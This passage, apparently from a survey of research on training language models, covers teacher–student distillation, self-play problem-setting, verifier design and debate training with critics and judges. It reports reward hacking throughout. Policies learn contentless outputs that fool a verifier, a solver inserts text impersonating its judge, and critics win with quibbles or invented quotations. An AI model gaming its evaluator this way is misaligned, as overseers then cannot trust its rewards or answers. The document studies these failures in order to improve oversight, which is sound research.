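Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one student on four different samples of the prompts, its score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4. The best teacher overall was a large one, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, whose students averaged 12.2. So a teacher's size doesn't reliably predict how useful it is, but large teachers are not bad in general.

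GPT-4 was the worst teacher in a separate comparison on other prompts. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 5.7 after learning from GPT-4 and 14.9 after learning from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the benchmarks favour long ones. If so, the gap is weak evidence of how well each model teaches.

Their explanation for the other results is compatibility: a university textbook may be excellent and still useless to a primary school pupil. They measure it by the student's average loss L on the teacher's answers before training, which is high if the student finds those answers improbable. They combine it with r, a reward model's average score for the answers:

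compatibility-adjusted reward = r / (1 + 3L)

A teacher with r = 10 and L = 1 scores 2.5, and a teacher with r = 8 and L = 0.6 scores 2.9, so the second should teach better. But the adjustment raised the rank correlation with the students' results only from 0.87, for the reward alone, to 0.89, and with a weaker reward model it lowered the correlation slightly. Better evidence that compatibility matters is that two of the five students, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, learned most from their own finished chat versions, ahead of every larger teacher.

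*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) varied the student's size much more widely. The students learned from solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. The paper compared training on long solutions, full of reflection and second attempts, with training on short ones. It also compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters with one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

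| Student's parameters | Short → long solutions | Small → large teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 → 14.8 | 20.4 → 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 → 27.0 | 33.0 → 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 → 40.3 | 39.4 → 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 → 48.9 | 42.3 → 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 → 59.2 | 49.9 → 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 → 73.0 | 53.0 → 59.5 |

Llama students showed the same pattern. Differences of a point or less could easily be chance, since one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, but the trend with size is clear. The same long solutions lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by seven points and raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score by almost fourteen.

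Li and colleagues call this a learnability gap between what the data contain and what the student can learn from them. It resembles the approximation error in a pipeline, where the input improves but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Missing knowledge seems to be part of the cause, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size.

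The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when one fifth of its training solutions were long and the rest short, better than with either kind alone. A small student can evidently learn something from a strong teacher, but not when all its training data comes from that teacher.

### Problems of the right difficulty

Self-play replaces the teacher with a loop in which a problem-setter writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and both learn by reinforcement from the results. The problem-setter and solver are usually the same model with different prompts.

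Difficulty matters here because of how the solver learns. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the solver is right with probability p. The average reward is p, so a right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the simplest case of the reward variance that Razin and colleagues linked to the speed of learning. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the solver is right half the time. It is zero when the solver is always wrong or always right, so the problem then gives the solver no learning signal.

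| Chance of solving the problem | Reward variance | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the decline less steep but doesn't prevent it. The average size of a weight becomes 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.1 and 0.2 at p = 0.01.

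A useful problem-setter therefore has to avoid problems that are too easy or too hard. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the problem-setter's reward. The model is given a topic but no example problems or answers. The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches its own most common answer, which is treated as correct. The problem-setter earns 1 if the solver's answers are neither all alike nor all different. If five attempts give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the three attempts that gave 12 earn 1, and so does the problem-setter. For programming, the problem-setter also writes five tests. The solver earns the fraction of tests that its program passes, and the problem-setter earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them.

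With models of 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming. Much of the gain on equations may have come from better formatting, because self-play that rewarded only correct formatting reached 55.3%.

These rewards measure disagreement, which is not quite the same as difficulty. An ambiguous question can split the solver's answers, and a perfect program will fail if one of its five tests is wrong. The problem-setter would earn as much reward for either of these as for a well-judged problem.

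Problems that the solver gets right only some of the time can also disappear. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one training algorithm quickly made the solver almost deterministic, so it solved each problem either nearly always or nearly never. That left the problem-setter few useful problems to set, and self-play ended at about the same solve rate as ordinary reinforcement learning. A different algorithm kept the solver's answers varied. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that self-play reduced variety. Freezing the problem-setter slowed this decline, probably because the shared model received updates from only one role.

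### A problem-setter that knows the answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to the truth prevents self-play from going wrong. The problem-setter wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. The problem-setter's reward was the solver's error rate, measured against either the program's real output or the output the problem-setter claimed. The solver's reward was either correctness or the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with the answer.

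They also tested with and without a gate that admits a program to the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They repeated everything in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

| Problem-setter's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
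| Real output | Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Correctness | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Correctness | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

A solver rewarded for agreement among its answers can earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Without the gate, the Python solvers reached this state within about 200 steps. All 16 attempts then earn a reward of 1, so there is no gradient to correct the solver. The Python runs also failed when the solver was rewarded for correctness, because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers.

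Pu and colleagues report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver was trained on agreement and there was no gate, the problem-setter that learned from real outputs caused a faster collapse than the one that learned from its own claims. They think its cleaner problems made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. This is weak evidence against truthful problem-setters, because both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in speed. On the artificial language, the truthful problem-setter gave the better result, 0.38 against 0.18.

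The gate is itself a check on the truth, since it removes problems that have no definite answer, and its accuracy mattered a great deal. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and correctness on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.004. The average across a broader mix of tests was still 0.33, slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

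Even with a perfectly strict gate, the solver stagnated once it had exhausted the stored problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems entered the pool. Loosening the gate to a 5% leak after 150 steps did not help. That run scored 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 for the strict gate.

### More accurate verifiers, worse policies

For mathematics, developers often use a verifier that applies fixed rules to compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that these verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of right ones, often because of unusual formatting. They made the verifier more accurate by adding a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck rejected answers, which raised the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

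They then fine-tuned the second-opinion model to verify better. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6, and on another dataset the score fell from 58.7 to 55.5.

After about 450 steps, the training reward had risen sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, was falling. The policy had learned to produce certain outputs that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Huang and colleagues later tried 13 kinds of attack on the verifiers. Five of the six they present as representative fooled the fine-tuned verifier more often than the original. The fine-tuned verifier's accuracy had been measured on real attempts at the problems, and the policy eventually stopped making such attempts.

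An even more accurate verifier avoided the problem, so accuracy was not the cause. This verifier gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. When it accepted an answer, it was right 90% of the time, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the true ones throughout training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong model as the verifier mattered most when answers were hard to check by rules, which is another reason to want accuracy.

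A verifier can do harm even when the learner does not exploit it. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) kept the learner, verifier and training recipe the same and changed only the task. The learner, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, wrote four answers to each question. A frozen Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimization then trained the learner to make the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

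On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and by 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 subjects, it rose by 3.8 points on the training questions and fell by 0.8 on new ones. Averaged across six combinations of learner and verifier on MMMU, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions and fell by 1.4 on new ones.

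The loss was easy to miss. Testing the learner on its training questions showed a gain in five of the six combinations, and that test might seem fair because the learner never saw the correct answers. The verifier also looked no worse on MMMU than on the other task. Lin measures the verifier by how often the answer it ranks highest is right, which was 52% for both tasks in comparable pools of answer pairs. In the smaller MMMU pool used for training, it was 41%, although at least one of the four answers was right 58% of the time.

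Lin explains the difference with two angles. The first is between the update that the verifier produces and the update that correct preferences would produce on the same questions. The second is between that correct update and the one that would help on new questions. If the angles add up to less than 90°, a small step in the verifier's direction must improve the preference objective on new questions. The sum was about 79° on MathVista and about 140° in one MMMU combination. A sum above 90° doesn't by itself show whether the step helps or hurts, but in the MMMU case the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the useful direction, with a cosine of −0.13.

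The verifier did not cause most of the missing benefit on MMMU, since even correct preference labels raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on new questions, compared with 6.7 points on the training questions. The average loss is uncertain because the test has only 200 questions and one combination accounts for more than half of the total decline.

To address this, Lin keeps only the pairs in which the verifier gives the chosen answer a confidence of at least 0.9. This raised the average change on new questions from −1.4 to +1.0. A further comparison, averaged over three training runs for the 4-billion-parameter learner, separates the effect of which pairs are kept from the effect of whether their labels are true.

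| Training data | Accuracy on new MMMU questions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| All pairs, verifier's labels | 50.5% |
| All pairs, correct labels | 51.2% |
| Confident pairs, verifier's labels | 54.0% |
| Confident pairs, correct labels | 54.8% |

On the same pairs, correct labels improved results by less than a point over the verifier's labels, while choosing better pairs improved them by more than three points. Correct labels on all the pairs would have given worse results than a fallible labeller's labels on the right subset.

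### Verifiers that improve the generator

Better verification can also help a great deal. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a verifier using the fact that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one. They give one copy of the model a reference solution along with the attempt to be checked. A second copy, which becomes the verifier, writes its own comments without seeing the reference, and training shifts its word probabilities towards those of the first copy. They also reward the verifier for correct verdicts.

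They then freeze this verifier and train an 8-billion-parameter generator to revise its solutions in response to the comments. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Before this training, the generator had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the accuracy of its first attempts, made without the verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. Further ordinary training gave no gain.

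Most of that improvement came from adding a verifier, and the rest came from making it better. On both groups of problems together, first-attempt accuracy started at 23.7%. It rose to 29.8% with training on the generator's own untrained comments, and to 31.2% with training on the better verifier's comments. The better verifier made more difference when it was also available during testing. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

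However, honest comments alone may not be the best training. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a solver with two commentators, one that points out real errors in wrong solutions and one that invents errors in right ones. The solver is not told which commentator a comment comes from. Its average score on several reasoning tests rose from 42.5 to 44.1 with the helpful commentator alone and to 45.5 with both. Wang and colleagues suspect that a solver trained with only one kind of commentator learns either to accept its comments too readily or to ignore them.

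The verifier and the generator can also be the same network. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to judge whether their own solutions were correct, using ground-truth labels. These models then solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They averaged 21.7% against 20.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 38.4% against 38.9% at 7 billion, where the model trained to verify used a quarter as many words. Here the knowledge needed to judge a solution is also useful for writing one, whereas sharing a network hurt the game-playing agents whose value critic memorized levels.

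In both of these successes, the reward came from ground truth rather than the verifier's judgment. A mistaken comment in Wu and Raghunathan's loop can spoil a revision, but the generator still gets no reward for a wrong answer. In the failures described by Huang and colleagues and by Lin, the verifier's judgment determined which answers the policy learned to repeat. Freezing the verifier does not explain the difference, because the verifiers in those failures were frozen too. Rewards based on a verifier's judgment can still work, as the gains on MathVista show. Whether they do depends on whether the policy can find the verifier's mistakes and whether what it learns carries over to new problems.

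Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much less models improve when they train without ground truth. Their models solved logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, judged their own solutions, and trained on the resulting preferences. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 31.0% to between 40.7% and 44.8%, depending on the method, compared with 53.3% with ground-truth verdicts. A 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched its ground-truth result, reaching 52.8% against 53.6%. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, probably because its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

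One comparison changes only the verifier in the second of two training rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model first trained on its own verdicts. It then reached at most 43.3% after a second round on its own verdicts and 53.2% after one on ground truth. On puzzles with six to eight people, larger than any it had trained on, it reached at most 20.8% with its own verdicts and 30.2% with ground truth.

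## Debate training: what a stronger or more honest critic does

A verifier that works alone has to catch every convincing mistake itself, and a policy under training will drift towards the mistakes the verifier misses. Debate training adds a critic that argues against each answer before the judge gives a verdict. In experiments so far, making this critic stronger or more honest has not reliably produced a better policy.

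### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In one of the paper's examples, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but each agent gains by raising whatever hurts the other's case.

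To see what the opponent adds, let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge accepts answer x to question q. Training on this verdict alone rewards any x that makes it true, including a wrong answer that sounds right. If an opponent can reply with an objection y, a winning answer x has to satisfy

H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y

so one good objection is enough to defeat a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and enough turns, a judge capable only of fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. This large class of problems includes finding the best move in Go when the number of turns is limited.

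Real debaters don't play perfectly, and one good lie can defeat a right answer. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. It could fail if, for instance, a long argument contains a flaw that the opponent cannot find.

Recent experiments use a simpler game in which one agent, the solver, proposes an answer and another, the critic, argues that it is wrong. The judge gives the solver a reward r between 0 and 1, and the critic gets 1 − r. After training, developers use only the solver's first answer. The system outcome is therefore the solver's accuracy, and the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on the solver.

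*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate training made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent gave no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, often a wrong one, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

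### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts set the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using different prompts to make it both solver and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of new problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

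In each debate, the solver reasons privately and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution and writes an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with a single-player baseline, in which the judge sees only the solution, and with training on the correct answers. In the baseline and debate runs, they used those answers only to measure the results.

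| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (single-player baseline) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% |

They summarize the benefit as the share of the gap between the baseline and ground truth that debate recovers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This share is quite uncertain because the gap is small. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate's peak is 73.7%, which would reduce the share to 23% even if the other two figures were exact. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes their comparison look more certain than it is.

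As training continued past the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but accuracy with a critic stayed close to its peak. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves because, on a task without known answers, a developer could not tell when to stop training the baseline.

The baseline solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver trained with a critic still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks.

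Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only about half of each training batch went to training the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Simpler changes to the baseline did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, reward hacking set in faster.

### How a less accurate judge can teach a better solver

Kenton and colleagues found that the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. But a solver can improve even when the judge does not stay reliable. In a similar, concurrent experiment by Wells and others (2026), the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the solver's accuracy rose.

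A small model shows how this is possible. Suppose the solver is right with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then

solver's expected reward = pa + (1 − p)b

judge's accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If a and b stay fixed, a small increase in p raises the solver's expected reward by (a − b) times that increase. The learning signal for being right therefore depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates, which can remain even when the judge is wrong most of the time. The table gives invented examples in which the solver is right 80% of the time.

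| What the critic does | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Judge's accuracy | Gap (a − b) | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Attacks right and wrong answers equally well | 50% | 10% | 58% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Attacks every answer, but wrong ones more effectively | 60% | 5% | 67% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Wins almost every debate | 2% | 1% | 21% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

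A critic that attacks right and wrong answers equally well makes the judge much less accurate. But a policy learns only from differences in reward, so the solver still gains as much from being right as it did with no critic. If the critic's attacks work somewhat better on wrong answers, the learning signal is stronger than with no critic, even though the judge is less accurate. The result from Wells and others fits this pattern. When the critic wins almost every debate, the learning signal nearly disappears, as it does for a GAN's generator trained against a perfect discriminator.

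The last column shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to score the judge. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In these examples it follows the gap more closely than accuracy does, so it is a better guide to what the solver can learn.

The solver can also increase its reward by changing a and b. With no critic in this example, making every wrong answer convincing would raise the expected reward by 0.10, while getting every answer right would raise it by only 0.08. Training can therefore favour persuasion over correct mathematics. A critic that exposes the solver's tricks makes persuasion less rewarding. This may be the critic's main contribution, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

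The judge can also become more accurate without helping the solver learn. If the solver always gets a problem wrong and a critic helps the judge reject every attempt, the rewards are all 0 and the solver gets no learning signal from that problem.

### Stopping the critic from winning too easily

The critic needed word limits. In preliminary experiments without them, its objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

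The order of play favours the critic, which sees the solution before writing and can tailor its objection, while the solver has to write something that will survive any objection. The word limits partly offset this advantage, but they apply only to the text that the judge sees, so the critic can still reason privately at any length to find an error.

One drawback of the limits is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. The limits also didn't make the critic's objections good. They still contained bold type, capital letters and claims that solutions had catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

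*TraceForge* (2026) describes a similar balance in training a discriminator to tell real reasoning from a generator's imitations. Before the two networks train together, the developers train the discriminator only until it gives the real example a probability at least 0.2 higher than the imitation. An earlier discriminator, smaller than the generator, scored well on new pairs by learning shortcuts, but the generator learned nothing from it.

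Letting the solver reply to the critic can also restore balance. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Even so, the solver reached higher accuracy than it did with the weakened judge alone. Adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further, nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no advantage.

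### Does a stronger critic help?

Gould, Martin and others (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, separated the effect of adding a critic from the effect of making it stronger. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model judged every pair. Without training any models, they imitated a trained solver by selecting high-scoring solutions, and a trained critic by selecting the critiques that lowered those scores the most.

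In principle, a stronger critic could change which solution wins. Suppose the judge scores two solutions after each of three critiques.

| Solution | Judge's scores | Average score | Score after the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |

Only one of the critiques finds the error in the wrong solution. With an ordinary critic, the wrong solution has the higher average score and wins, but the right solution wins if the critic always finds the most damaging critique. That stronger critic would instead make the wrong solution win if a convincing lie could lower the right solution's score to 0.1. Whether a stronger critic helps therefore depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim.

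Gould and others tested critics on 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic prevented the drop. A critic also raised accuracy on formal proofs. Strengthening the critic by selecting the most damaging critiques brought no further measurable improvement on any of the three tasks.

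A rebuttal round improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where the solver won more debates but was right less often. On proofs, letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

The experiment had too few questions to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so critiques often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. This method can only select among answers that the solver already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a solver a trick that works on nearly every problem, such as impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. An ordinary critic may be good enough until the solver learns to get past it.

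Kenton and colleagues conclude from preliminary training experiments that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. When they used frozen outside models as critics, the results were no better than with no critic. But the outside critics were also different models, so being frozen may not have been their only weakness.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Its critic names one specific error that an answer probably contains, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checks the claim. If the validator confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter generator.

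| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

With the frozen critic, the generator became more precise partly by writing less. The co-trained critic led the generator to state more correct facts, which Wu and colleagues regard as the more genuine improvement. A reader who mainly wants to avoid errors might still prefer the biographies written with the frozen critic, because they contained fewer errors.

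In programming, the frozen critic's tests became less effective over three rounds. The share that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the generator learned to avoid the kinds of mistake they targeted. The co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was much smaller. It solved 93.3% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark with the co-trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

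A co-trained critic can also be too weak at first. In a run with an 8-billion-parameter generator, factual precision fell from 0.653 to 0.641 while the critic was still proposing minor or nonexistent errors. Precision later rose to 0.889.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives another reason to keep updating the critic. As a model improves, criticism that once helped it may become redundant, and advice that was too difficult to follow may become useful. The method trains the critic on how well its comments help the model revise, not on whether it wins an argument.

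### Honest and adversarial critics

In most of their debate runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty is to the truth, and to confirm a solution if it found no important flaw. Early in training the critic often confirmed solutions, but by the end it rarely did. A critic told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

The reward explains why. If the solution is right and the critic confirms it, all eight votes will probably go to the solver and the critic will earn 0. If the critic instead quibbles about the wording of the problem and wins two of the eight votes, it earns 0.25, so training favours quibbling regardless of the prompt's instructions.

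The researchers also tried a dishonest critic with the weakened judge, telling the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion and the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon stopped following this instruction because right answers earned more reward. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate. But the solver's peak accuracy was about the same, as one would expect if the invented errors hurt right and wrong answers about equally.

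Kenton and colleagues tested rewards that favoured honesty by freezing the solver and training two critics using ground truth. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded the other for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. This was much harder to learn, and the critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely have changed them.

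Because the solver was frozen, this experiment does not show how an honest critic would affect a solver's accuracy. The method also needs correct answers, which a developer could use to train the solver directly. But the experiment does suggest that making a critic more truthful achieves little if the judge cannot use its critiques. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate made human judges more accurate but gave most AI judges no comparable gain.

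An honest critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. Their critic could agree or disagree with the solution. Their post on the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, contrasts this with designs that force the critic to object. Debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no difference.

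When the critic doesn't know the right answer, objecting to everything can be more useful than agreeing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple case. A question has two possible answers, and the solver has to support its choice with one of two arguments. One argument always leads to the correct verdict, while with the other, the judge gives whatever verdict the critic asks for. The solver starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

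Suppose the critic always agrees with the solver. The solver has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If it does, it wins every round and never corrects its mistake, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. If the critic always objects, every combination loses except the right answer with the strong argument. The solver then tries 1.5 losing combinations on average before it finds the winning one, so it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

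Cooperation can also work better than opposition. Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which two opposed debaters, each following a strategy that is optimal for its own goal, can give wrong answers in half of all rounds. Debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake, because they can choose arguments to find out how the judge decides instead of trying to win. This is a worst-case result for debaters that already know every rule the judge might be using, so it doesn't show how often cooperation would be better for language models.

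Even cooperating debaters depend heavily on the judge. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that the debaters can guarantee with a faultless judge. If k of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. When a model learns directly from labelled answers, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. The random verdicts in Wu and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case, and they left the generator slightly less precise than it was before training.

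## How judges change when a critic is added

A critic can affect a solver only through the judge's verdicts, so its value depends on how the judge responds to its objections. The judge may use them to find errors it would have missed, or it may stop checking the solution and just agree with the critic.

### When the judge lacks information

The most encouraging early result came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which two copies of a small language model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge could not read the story and saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, because the original version agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, even though the adviser was right only half the time.

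The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶) as the debaters got better at winning, but it did not rise when a lone adviser was trained instead, an arrangement called consultancy. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the adviser apparently quoted less. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge much better than the adviser's did, so the adviser had probably learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

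Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing evidence for both answers, and the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one adviser and 77% of the time in debates. It was right 75% of the time when it read a case for each answer, written by advisers who never saw each other's arguments.

This judge lacked facts that the debaters supplied. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk covering the study, mentions that DeepMind researchers got no positive results from debate on exam-style questions with no hidden text. Later experiments have mostly used judges who can see everything.

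### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic could help only by making the solution easier to check. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged. In the consultancy baseline, the solver defended its own solution with no critic.

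They scored verdicts with macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting everything. The F1 score for right solutions is

2 × (right solutions accepted) / (all solutions accepted + all right solutions)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for accepting correct solutions and one for rejecting wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

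Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only gains above about 3 to 5 points there, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

The verdicts in the table come from runs without the solver's defence or later rebuttals. The critic's scores follow from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

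| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge without critic | Critic | Judge with critic | Judge's own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% → 100% |
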